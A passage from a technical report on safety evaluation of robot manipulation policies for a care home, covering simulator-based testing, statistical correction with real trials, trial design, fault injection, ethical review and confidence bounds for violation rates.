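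The two studies differ in at least three ways, one of which is how Jeon and colleagues trained their model. A video generator usually learns from real earlier frames, but in use it builds on its own imperfect ones, so errors accumulate. They trained theirs partly on its own predictions, which kept long videos more stable. Their model was also much faster than Ctrl-World, though Ctrl-World produced videos of similar quality on some measures when given more computing steps. Better video may therefore explain only part of the difference.

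The scoring also differed. Jeon and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 that gives partial credit for what the policy achieved before the video went wrong. For example, a run scores 3 if an object in the video falls apart just as the gripper touches it. When runs were scored only as success or failure, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922, so the scale improved a match that was already close.

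Finally, RoboWorld used more than 500 runs per policy across many scenes, while PolaRiS used six scenes. Random errors in the videos average out over many runs, and Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added runs. They didn't rank the eight policies using Ctrl-World, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

Hallucinated contact remained a problem in RoboWorld, where Jeon and colleagues still saw objects disintegrate or change shape after the robot touched them. The ranking of policies still held because much of a policy's score comes from going to the right object, which happens before contact. A safety test has to focus on contact and the moments just after it, because that is when a person is hurt. GPT-4o was also a lenient judge. Over about 100 videos, it scored roughly one point higher than a human judge, and it sometimes reported success when almost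 nothing in the scene had changed. A team that used such a judge to count safety violations would first have to check how many it missed.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team can use an inaccurate simulator if it measures the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this. The team draws conditions at random from those it wants to assess and simulates all of them. It also runs a small random sample of them on the real robot, so that each real trial has a simulated partner. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

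μ = (1/N) Σfⱼ + (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score in N simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score f in n paired trials. If the simulated scores are too low, the second term is positive and raises the estimate.

In one experiment, a policy that had learned to pick up a toy tomato was tested on other objects. Across 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, the real scores averaged 0.246 and the simulated scores 0.188, a difference of 0.058. Another 700 simulated objects averaged 0.174, and adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.232. The method also gives a confidence interval (a range that should contain the true average).

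The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With a very large number of simulated trials, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the paired differences. The simulation therefore helps only if the variance of Y − f is smaller than the variance of Y alone. This requires

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores and σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the simulated and real scores. If both vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

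| Test | Correlation of pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, π0 scored 98% on the real robot, which left little variation to predict, so the simulator's errors only added noise. Commissioning is likely to have the same problem because a policy that is nearly ready for release should rarely break a safety limit. If it did so in 1% of real trials and 1% of simulated ones, but in unrelated trials, the differences between real and simulated results would have about twice the variance of the real results. Using the simulated trials would then make the estimate less precise.

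The correlations reported for PolaRiS and RoboWorld don't show whether the method will help, because they compare the average scores of different policies. This method needs the simulator to predict which trials a single policy will fail, and a simulator could rank eight policies perfectly without doing that. Before running thousands of simulated trials, the team should run a few dozen pairs and compare the two variances.

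The correction is also valid only if the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions in the larger simulation. If staff run real trials only in the morning with cooperative residents, the correction won't apply to tired residents in the evening. Badithela and colleagues had trouble meeting this condition because no large collection of real objects with matching digital copies existed. They had about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated ones from an existing library.

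### Searching for failures automatically

Simulating ordinary deliveries mostly produces ordinary results. To find unsafe behaviour faster, a team can use a guided search like the one that moved a virtual person around a robot's protective zone, but vary the whole scene. The care home's search might work like this:

1. The team lists what may vary within the operating domain, such as the lighting, the objects on the table, the wording of the request, and when a resident leans forward.
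2. It chooses a danger score, such as the smallest distance between the robot's forearm and a simulated face.
3. The program runs a varied batch of scenes, keeps the most dangerous ones, changes them slightly and runs them again.
4. The team removes changes one at a time to find out which ones cause the failure, then stages the scene on the real robot with a dummy.

The last step matters because the program will also find flaws in the simulator. If a simulated cup passes through a table, the team can't learn anything about the policy from the resulting collision.

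The type of simulator determines what testers can vary and measure. A physics simulator suits a search for near misses because it provides exact distances. A world model suits tests for hazards that depend on what an object is, since a tester can edit a pair of scissors into a photograph. SimFoundry can vary a scanned room by moving objects or replacing a mug with one of a different shape.

A simulator can also mislead a team about which conditions most need testing on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three physics simulators with a real arm, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. One simulator, REALM, reproduced this order, but in another, VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most and unfamiliar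 objects mattered much less. A team relying on VLA-Arena might therefore use its real trials to test layout changes when it should be testing unfamiliar objects. Each policy had only about 45 real runs per type of change, which gives a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so some of the close rankings on the real arm could be due to chance.

However good the search, the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a violation, the robot won't necessarily fail in 30% of deliveries, because the program chose those runs for being dangerous. The overall rate is

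P(violation) = Σ P(c) × P(violation | c)

where c is a set of conditions, P(c) is how often it occurs, and the sum covers all possible conditions. A search can find conditions in which violations are likely, but it provides no information about P(c).

Suppose the search finds that the robot's arm hits the dummy in 40% of runs when low sun shines on a patterned sleeve and the resident leans forward. The same search result would mean a collision about every four days if this combination occurs in one handover in 100, or about every 11 years if it occurs in one in 100,000.

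If the team knows how often conditions occur in reality, it can correct for the program choosing some of them more often than that. It weights each run by p/q, where p is how often the run's conditions occur in reality and q is how often the program was set to choose them. If half the runs use a condition found in 1% of handovers, each of those runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used it to test self-driving software. They also warn that the real mix of conditions is hard to model, which can bias the result. The weights can't account for dangerous conditions that the program had no chance of choosing, and the result is still a rate in simulation.

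The care home could count sunny afternoons and patterned sleeves, but it would struggle to estimate how often a resident will stumble towards the arm while another calls the robot away. When the team has reproduced a failure on the real robot but can't estimate its frequency, it should add the failure to the hazard list, then remove the cause or protect against it, without assuming that the conditions are rare.

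## Designing physical trials under near-real conditions

Restaging a simulated failure with a dummy shows that the failure is real, but the team needs a planned series of physical trials under near-real conditions to measure how often the robot goes wrong in the lounge. The trials use the same robot, weights and control stack that the home will use, and they reproduce the site's objects, layout, lighting and human behaviour while keeping the risk to people low. In the care home, the team uses the residents' own cups and armchairs, runs trials in the low sun at four o'clock, and includes someone who reaches for the cup too early. A dummy or a trained carer plays this role at first.

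The whole trial setup has to match the deployment because results depend on more than the policy. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat the system under test as a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment and whoever delegates the task. Changing the commands available to a model can change the outcome even if its weights stay the same. The team should freeze the software versions, speed limits and camera positions before the first counted run, and start a new series if any of them changes.

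### How trials differ from demonstrations and benchmarks

A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once. Zhu and Cai accept one completed run as useful evidence of feasibility but point out that it reveals little about rare harm. Whoever made a demonstration video also chose which run to show. In a trial, the team fixes the conditions and scoring rules beforehand and keeps the results of every run.

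Laboratory benchmarks run trials under conditions suited to comparing models, and even those comparisons can be unreliable. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learning methods for robot hands. Of these, 98 define success, each differently, and only 70 report the number of trials behind their success rates. One paper on grasping required the hand to hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation.

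Moving trials out of the laboratory doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes and food courts. In one part of the study, evaluators made up tasks using objects they found on site, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. In another, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task at the test site and trained the policies on them. On a Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of five VLAs in the first part but top in the second, where it averaged 84% success. The two parts used different tasks and starting weights, so the reversal can't be attributed to the extra training alone. Still, it gives a care home reason to be cautious about relying on somebody else's ranking.

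### Choosing the scenario cells

A scenario cell is one combination of task, environment, person and condition, and its results are counted separately. The care home's operating domain has six tasks (handing over or collecting cups, glasses and towels) and two environments. If the team lists five kinds of people and six conditions, there are 6 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 360 cells. Ten six-minute runs in each cell would take 360 hours.

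A smaller design requires only that every pair of values occur together in at least one cell, so that the robot carries glasses in dim light at least once and encounters a walking frame in the corridor at least once. Here 36 cells are enough, since each of the six tasks must be paired with each of the six conditions, and the people and places can be spread across those combinations. But some dangers arise only when three or four factors coincide. The simulated collision described earlier involved low sun, a patterned sleeve and a resident who leaned forward. The team should take such combinations from its hazard list and simulation results and give each one a cell.

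A cell is safety-critical if a mistake there could seriously hurt someone, even if the situation is rare. The team should run more trials in these cells than their share of daily deliveries would suggest, and report the results separately. Suppose the robot completes 300 easy deliveries without a violation and hits the dummy in two of ten difficult ones. The overall violation rate is 0.6%, but the rate in the difficult cell is 20%.

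A small part of the matrix might look like this.

| Task | Place | Person | Condition | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a cup | Lounge | Seated resident with steady hands | Daylight | No |
| Hand over a towel | Lounge | Seated resident who leans forward | Low sun, patterned sleeve | Yes: arm near face |
| Collect a cup | Lounge | Resident asleep under a blanket | Television on | Yes: detector may miss her |
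| Carry glasses | Corridor | Resident with a walking frame | Two people passing | Yes: trip or fall |
| Fetch "that one" | Lounge | Member of staff | Water beside a harmless stand-in for disinfectant | Yes: wrong item |
| Hand over a cup | Lounge | Wheelchair user | 10 p.m., one lamp, one carer on duty | Yes: trapped forearm |

The last row lies outside the current operating domain, which ends at 8 p.m. Residents get thirsty after that, so the home may want to extend the robot's hours. The team should first check that, with the present settings, a request at 10 p.m. leaves the robot on its dock and brings a carer. It can then enable night operation under supervision and test the handover.

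Testing the robot at night with a resident in a wheelchair combines several difficulties. A camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, which blurs moving hands. The wheelchair's footplates stick out where the robot's base would otherwise park. The arm could trap the resident's forearm against an armrest, and she can't back away if her wheels are locked. Blackout blinds at noon reproduce the darkness but not a drowsy resident or a carer who is busy two rooms away, so the last runs have to take place at night.

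### Deciding what counts before the first run

A handover might count as successful if, within three minutes, the recipient holds the cup, the gripper has let go and the arm has withdrawn. Abuelsamen notes that the giver must release the object only after the receiver has it. The team should time the release with the gripper's force sensor, because a video may not show who was bearing the weight. The team should also assess the result independently of the policy. Abuelsamen describes a study that instead used the controller's own prediction that it had reached its goal to decide when to measure the error.

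Safety violations need a separate list, with a way to measure each one:

- The arm exceeds 0.25 metres per second within 50 centimetres of a person (joint log and tracked positions).
- The robot touches a person other than through the item it is handing over (force sensors and video).
- The gripper lets go before the recipient has hold of the item (force sensor).
- The robot picks up an item outside the permitted list (video).

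*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows two rules that the team could borrow. It takes each limit from a standard, a hardware rating or another outside reference, never from the results of the policies under test. It also drops a limit when the task requires breaking it. For example, putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt limit is dropped. But the limit is dropped for the whole run, so the benchmark may miss a dangerous tilt on the way to the rack. A care-home team could instead switch limits on and off by stage of the delivery.

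Their severity score is also useful. For each broken limit, it is

d = min(1, excess / (severe value − limit))

where the excess is how far the measurement went past the limit. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. A plain count treats the two alike. The scores for tilt and force use different scales, however, so 0.5 on one doesn't represent as much harm as 0.5 on the other. The 200-newton limit comes from simulated scenes without people, and it would be far too high for a resident's face.

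Near misses should also have their own category, because a policy that sets off towards a resident with the wrong cup and drops it on the way has still made the wrong choice. In their real-robot tests of hazardous instructions, Chen and colleagues separated completed hazards from runs in which the arm began the dangerous movement and then stalled.

Testers also have to set the rules for stopping a run, including the time limit, in advance. Toyota researchers found that a robot stood mugs upright more often in reality than in simulation. A time limit ended each simulated run, while an operator decided when to stop each real one. When the researchers cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

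A supervisor should hold an emergency stop and press it whenever a person might get hurt. With a dummy in the chair, the supervisor can let the run continue to see whether the arm makes contact. The team should also have a rule for halting the whole series, for example after any contact with a head, until they find the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators end any run that risked damaging the robot or the objects, and scored it as zero. They stopped testing one policy on the drawer after a single run and another on the microwave after nine, and scored the remaining runs as zero too. The second policy, GR00T N1.7, therefore has 0% success both on the microwave, where the researchers stopped it for safety, and on stacking cups, where it failed 25 times. A footnote in the results distinguishes the two, but the average counts both as zero. The care home should record interrupted runs under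 their own label, however it later scores them.

### Order, starting positions and blinding

If the team tests the old weights in the morning and the new ones in the evening, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the policy or the light. The robot also changes during the day. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) saw one policy's scores fall after about eight hours of continuous testing, which they attribute to overheating motors.

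*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the LBM team at Toyota Research Institute (2025), is the clearest example of how to compare policies fairly. A large behaviour model, or LBM, is a policy trained on many tasks at once, in this case on about 1,700 hours of recordings. The team tested whether this broad training helps a two-armed robot learn a particular task, compared with training on that task alone. It ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

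1. The team chose a starting scene and grouped one run of every policy into a bundle.
2. A random draw set the order of the policies within the bundle.
3. The evaluator saw the desired scene laid over the live camera picture and moved the objects until the two matched.
4. The evaluator ran the policies without knowing which was which, and reset the scene after each run.
5. For each run, the evaluator answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it.

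After further training on each task, the broadly trained models did better overall than models trained on one task alone. They also needed about a third to a fifth as many task recordings to reach the same performance.

The study's choice of conditions is its main weakness as evidence for a safety decision. The researchers tried various changes to the scene and avoided those that made the policies fail from many starting positions, because such failures reveal little about which policy is better. They also aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, and they present the relative rates as more important than the absolute ones. These choices are sound for comparing training methods, but a commissioning team needs to seek out the conditions in which its robot fails.

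The Toyota researchers acknowledge that they also didn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again. This matters less to the care home, which will run one fixed set of weights, but it matters when a supplier retrains the policy and offers the old results as evidence for the new version.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which people at seven universities chose their own tasks instead of following a fixed set. Each evaluator set up any scene they liked, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. Evaluators received only the policies' network addresses, so they didn't know which models they were judging. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated which one they preferred and explained why.

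Evaluators made 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in all. The ranking from pairs agreed better with this full set than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did. Part of that advantage arises because the pairs and the full set share the same tasks, while the conventional evaluation used others. Still, a wide range of scenes is a reasonable test for policies that developers advertise as general.

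Nguyen and colleagues object that RoboArena uses only one type of robot, makes it hard to vary one factor at a time and, like other projects that depend on students and volunteers, is difficult to sustain. Atreya and colleagues concede the first two points and describe their method as a complement to smaller, controlled tests. To make the work sustainable, they give evaluators credits towards tests of their own policies. Nguyen and colleagues hired full-time operators instead, but their rankings for one low-cost arm were inconsistent. When they split that arm's sites into two halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings agreed on only 59% of the pairs of models, where chance would give 50%.

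Evaluators' preferences in RoboArena are also a poor measure of safety. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score and preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, though a resident with a tremor might prefer the other.

Blinding is harder when people are within reach of the arm, because a supervisor who knows a policy's habits can intervene sooner. Atreya and colleagues deal with a similar problem by having a trained evaluator, ready to step in, test each new policy before they send it to anyone else. The care home can tell the supervisor at the emergency stop which version is running and withhold that from the people who score the recordings. If there is only one version to assess, the team can mix in runs with the previous weights or with a person steering the robot, so that the scorers can't assume they are watching the product the home wants to buy.

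### Logging interventions and auditing the scores

Some interventions are easy to miss, such as a carer nudging the cup closer to the gripper or telling a resident to wait. These help the robot just as grabbing its arm does. For each intervention, the log should give the time, the person or device that acted, the reason and the preceding ten seconds of data from every layer of the stack. It should also include the safety filter's corrections, since a policy that needs 40 corrections per delivery is relying heavily on the filter.

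People also make mistakes when they score trials. The Toyota researchers had a separate group re-check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world runs, some of them from earlier rounds of testing. The checkers disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases and with 6.25% of the answers to individual questions. The researchers then compared the recorded successes with those implied by the answers and corrected five runs.

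An error rate of 2.31% is small when policies succeed about half the time, but it could produce more false violations than real ones when violations are rare. Suppose 500 runs contain five real violations, and scorers wrongly flag 2.31% of the other 495. They would report about 16 violations instead of five. Missed violations would be worse, because a tired scorer who overlooks two of the five makes the robot look safer than it is. The team should measure speeds and forces with instruments wherever it can, have a second person review every flagged run, and re-score a random sample of the rest.

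### Letting a robot run its own trials

AutoEval removes most of the human work from physical trials. One learned model classifies the final image as a success or failure, and another steers the arm to put the objects back. The first needed about 1,000 example images to train, and the second about 100 demonstrations. In one 24-hour period, the system ran about 850 trials and needed human help three times. Across six policies and five table-top tasks, its success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run tests.

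Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 50 runs of one task and found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes. They consider it accurate enough to rank policies. Among other limitations, they list that it is restricted to table tops, scores runs only as success or failure, and lacks tests with changed lighting or camera angles. They add that a mobile robot would raise new problems of resetting whole rooms and operating safely.

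AutoEval's handling of motor failures is a more serious problem for safety work. In many of the 50 runs, the arm hit its surroundings so hard that a motor failed. AutoEval restarts the motor, repeats the trial and leaves the failed attempt out of the success rate. This makes sense for measuring skill at moving a toy aubergine, but in a care home the team wants to count those hard impacts. AutoEval's reports list motor restarts separately, so the evidence isn't lost. The care home could use a similar system overnight in a locked lounge to measure grasping, provided that the team reads the list of restarts before the success rate.

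### Dummies, staff and residents

The team can test the robot with three kinds of stand-in or person, and should start with an instrumented dummy because it can't get hurt. Force and pressure sensors in places such as the dummy's face and forearms measure how hard the robot hits it. The dummy can sit under a blanket, slump or roll into the robot's path, but it can't reproduce a person grabbing the gripper or changing their mind. As in the force tests, the robot's safety software has to treat the dummy as a person.

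Props for hazardous tasks also need to look dangerous without being dangerous. Chen and colleagues disconnected the power strip from the mains and left the cigarette unlit.

Once tests with dummies have shown that the protective functions work, trials with trained staff can begin. The carer draws a card at random and follows its instruction: reach late, pull the cup sideways, or stand up halfway through. In *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs* (2026), the researchers themselves played the chemists in three situations: using equipment that the robot needed, blocking its path, or working in a group in front of it. Such trials are cheap and repeatable, but people who know a robot tend to be predictable around it. A 35-year-old carer who is waiting for the arm to stop will also move away faster than an 88-year-old resident.

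In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), participants wore virtual reality headsets and walked on a special platform past a virtual robot that handed over objects. A similar test could show the care home how close to the robot people are willing to pass, although they wouldn't feel the weight of a real cup.

Only real residents can show how residents will behave around the robot. *HRIBench* (2026) warns that its simulated people cannot fully capture the variability and ambiguity of human behaviour. A resident may thank the robot and pat its arm, hold on to the cup and the gripper together, or ignore the robot because she thinks it is for someone else. No script would include all of these behaviours, because the team won't have thought of them all. When a new one appears, the team should record it as a new cell and repeat it with staff or a dummy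 before residents take part again.

### What ethical review requires

An independent committee normally has to approve research with human participants before anyone recruits them. It will want to know why the trial can't use a dummy or a member of staff instead, what the earlier tests found, how the team has reduced the remaining risks and when the team will stop the trial. Participants must understand what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse or leave without any effect on their care. In the virtual-reality study, participants could stop at any time. Staff need the same freedom, so their manager shouldn't ask for volunteers.

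Whether an acceptance test counts as research depends on the country. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so they may not cover a test meant only for one building. The arm poses the same risk to the resident either way, so the home should seek independent review even if the law doesn't require it.

Dementia makes consent harder to obtain. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act allows research with people who cannot consent only under strict conditions. One is that the research would not be comparably effective if it included only people who can consent. The researchers must also consult someone who knows the person, and must withdraw any participant who seems to object. A team would therefore have to show that residents with dementia behave differently around the robot in ways that matter to safety. The team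 could probably show this, but it should first run all the trials that don't need these residents.

A visitor or a neighbour in the next armchair hasn't agreed to take part in the trial. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that people can bear the consequences of a system without having delegated anything to it, and so need their own ways to be notified, object and seek a remedy. In the lounge, that could mean a sign at the door, a time when the robot stays docked and a named person who takes complaints. Cameras also record bystanders. Nguyen and colleagues blur faces in their recordings, and a care home could do the same once its scorers have checked how close the arm came to each face.

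### Injecting faults

A fault that appears by chance once a year probably won't appear in a two-week trial, so the team has to cause it. Before doing so, the team should write down how the robot should respond.

| Fault | How the team causes it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | A cloth over the wrist camera during a reach; later, software that repeats the last image | Stop and call staff |
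| Delay | Software holds back each action until the total delay reaches 250 milliseconds, then 500 | Work safely at 250, stop at 500 |
| Ambiguous request | "Bring me that one", with two cups on the table | Ask which cup before touching either |
| Person steps in | A dummy on a trolley rolls into the arm's path | Stop before contact |

Repeating the same camera image is a harder test than covering the camera with a cloth. A black image is easy to detect, but a frozen one looks like a room where nothing is moving, so the policy may keep reaching for a hand that has moved. The team should also confirm that the laser scanner still stops the robot when the policy's cameras fail. The 250-millisecond limit comes from the calibration record.

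Testers can vary the wording of instructions by degrees. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has graded levels in simulation, which include randomly shifted objects and paraphrased instructions. Trials in the care home could start with "bring the blue cup," move on to "the blue one, please," and then have two residents ask for different things at once.

Timing matters most when a person steps in. If the trolley always starts two seconds into the run, the team tests only one part of the reach. It is better to start the trolley when the arm reaches a position chosen at random for each run, so that the dummy sometimes arrives just as the gripper lets go. *HARP-Bench* (2026) uses a related idea in simulation, running the events that involve simulated people in a closed loop with the robot. The first physical runs should use a soft dummy at low speed. The team can combine faults, such as a person stepping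 in during a delay, after the robot has handled each one alone.

Some runs should contain no fault, since a robot that stops every time would otherwise get a perfect score. *WAtcher* (2026) used this design on a real arm, staging three hazards, including a bottle in the arm's path and a cup near the edge of a table, in 20 layouts each and adding 20 similar layouts without the hazard for each. With the policy alone, hazards occurred in 43 of the 60 layouts with hazards, and the robot completed 18 tasks. With a learned safeguard, hazards fell to 6 and completions rose to 44. The safeguard raised 3 false alarms in the 60 harmless layouts.

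### What measures of task success leave out

In the same test, the unprotected policy had 43 hazards and 18 completions across 60 layouts. These add up to 61, so at least one run must have both completed its task and caused a hazard.

Runs that complete the task unsafely can be common. Fan and colleagues re-scored widely used simulated benchmarks against limits on force, tilt and disturbance of nearby objects. Fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. A small pilot on a real arm, scored from video, also found successful runs that were unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026), which also looks at hazards before and after the task, reports that about 71% of successful runs broke a safety requirement. When warned about the specific hazard, the policy completed fewer tasks, and 73% of its successes were still unsafe. The problem also affects how a robot's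 base moves. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out that the usual scores for robots that follow spoken directions can count a run as a success even if the robot bumps into walls and furniture on the way.

The team should count violations across all runs, then show how they divide between successes and failures. A robot that bruises a resident's cheek has hurt her whether or not it completes its task. Judged only by unsafe successes, the policy OpenVLA looked best of the 18 on one set of benchmarks, with 10.8% of its runs both successful and unsafe. But it broke a limit in 22.6% of all runs, so more than half of its unsafe runs were failures, which that measure leaves out.

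These numbers may exaggerate the danger, so reports should give severity along with the count. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres breaks one of Fan and colleagues' limits but harms nobody, and they describe their limits as proxies for use in simulated scenes, not as a certification of physical safety. Their scenes also contain no people, so the results leave out harm to people, the main concern in a care home. *HABIT* (2026), a set of tasks that people and robots share, comes closer by scoring human safety separately. A robot fails that score if it collides with the person or touches an object the person is holding.

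Even that score would not reflect the distress of a resident who flinches every time the arm unfolds, or who stops asking for water because the robot frightens her. Force sensors can't detect either reaction. After each session, someone she trusts should ask her how it went, and the carers should note whether she drinks less in the following days.

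## How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose the care-home robot makes 20 deliveries in a trial and all of them succeed. A robot that fails one delivery in ten would still have a 12% chance of doing the same (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The team therefore has to work out which true success rates are compatible with this result.

### Confidence bounds

A confidence bound is a limit on the true rate, computed from trial results by a method that is correct a stated fraction of the time. To find a lower bound for the 20 deliveries, the team tries different values for the true success rate p. If the runs are independent, the chance of 20 successes is p²⁰, which is 36% when p is 95%, 12% when p is 90%, and 2.5% when p is 83.2%. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is 83.2%, as Gao and colleagues calculate, and 20 successes in 20 deliveries can't rule out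 a failure rate of one in six at this confidence level.

For safety violations, only the upper limit on the violation rate matters, because nobody is harmed if the robot is safer than claimed. A one-sided bound therefore assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the upper limit. After 20 runs without a violation, that limit is 13.9%.

The 95% means that if many teams tested robots this way, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct. It isn't the probability that this particular robot's rate is within its bound, which would also depend on how likely each possible rate seemed before the trial.

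When a series includes violations, the exact upper bound is the rate p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where n is the number of runs, k is the number of violations, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k violations or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The Wilson interval is a common approximation. It keeps every p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z standard errors, so that |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

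(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit is 83.9%, close to the exact figure. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 100% plus or minus nothing.

Wilson intervals work well for success rates, but when a series has no violations, their upper bound on the violation rate is slightly too low. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 clean runs, yet a robot with a true violation rate of 1% would produce 268 clean runs 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The team should use the exact bound for violations.

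Robotics papers often rely on very few trials. Abuelsamen found 39 papers on robot hands that report the number of real trials per task or condition. The median was 15 and the most common number was 10. Even ten successes in ten trials give a lower confidence limit of only 69% for the success rate. A team needs about 100 trials to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points.

### The zero-failure rule

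If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The required n is 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n. Yang and colleagues call this approximation the rule of three.

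At six minutes a run, 299 runs take about 30 hours and 2,995 runs take about 300 hours. Both are feasible, but neither limit on the violation rate is strict. At 60 handovers a day, even a violation rate of 0.1% means one violation about every 17 days.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions the team tested. If the team spreads 299 clean runs over 36 scenario cells, each cell gets about eight, which supports only a violation rate below 31% for that cell. To claim a rate below 1% for the cell in which a resident leans towards the arm in low sun, the team needs 299 clean runs in that cell alone.

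The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. To show that dangerous failures happen less often than once in a given period, the team has to run the robot for about three times that period without one. A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the weakest that performance level d allows for a safety function, would therefore take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot working 12 hours a day would need 684 years.

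### Allowing for a few violations

A zero-failure plan often rejects good robots. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. The team can instead decide beforehand to allow a few violations and run a longer series. Passing any plan in the table supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%.

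| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A robot whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit will almost certainly pass the longer plans, but one at half the limit will fail them more often than not. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by trial and error, also describes how the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Its example uses a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, which takes only about 45 runs without a failure.

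The team has to choose the plan before seeing the results. If it restarts the count after each violation, even a bad robot will eventually complete 299 clean runs. A robot with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one series of 299 runs and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Restarting is legitimate if the team has found the cause of the violation and changed the robot, because the new count then applies to a different robot. The report should still include the abandoned series.

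### When trials are not independent

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Twenty runs on the same afternoon share the same light, camera calibration, furniture and operator. If the robot's detector works in that light, all twenty will probably go well, and the last ten will add little evidence to the first ten.

Yang and colleagues estimate the loss with a formula from survey sampling:

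n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per session, and ρ is the within-session correlation. The runs are independent when ρ is 0, while each session counts as only one run when ρ is 1, because all its runs have the same result. With 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20 and a ρ of 0.1, n_eff is 300/2.9, or about 103. The upper bound on the failure rate after a series with no failures then rises from 1% to 2.9%.

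To make up for this, the team would need 867 runs if it did 20 per session, but only 419 if it did five per session. The shorter sessions would require 84 sessions instead of 44. Running a few trials on each of many days therefore uses robot time better than running many trials on a few days.

A series with no violations can't be used to estimate ρ by the method Yang and colleagues suggest, because that method relies on results varying between sessions. The team can instead estimate ρ from a measurement that does vary, such as the smallest distance between the arm and the dummy's face, and assume that violations cluster in the same way. A more cautious option is to count sessions rather than trials. Fifteen sessions without a violation support the claim that fewer than 18% of sessions would include one.

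*LEAF* (2026) evaluated robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. Each model attempted three versions of each of 40 tasks, for a total of 120 tests. Results from the same task may not be independent, since a model that can't do the task may fail all three versions, so the comparison between models treats each task as a unit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of tests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

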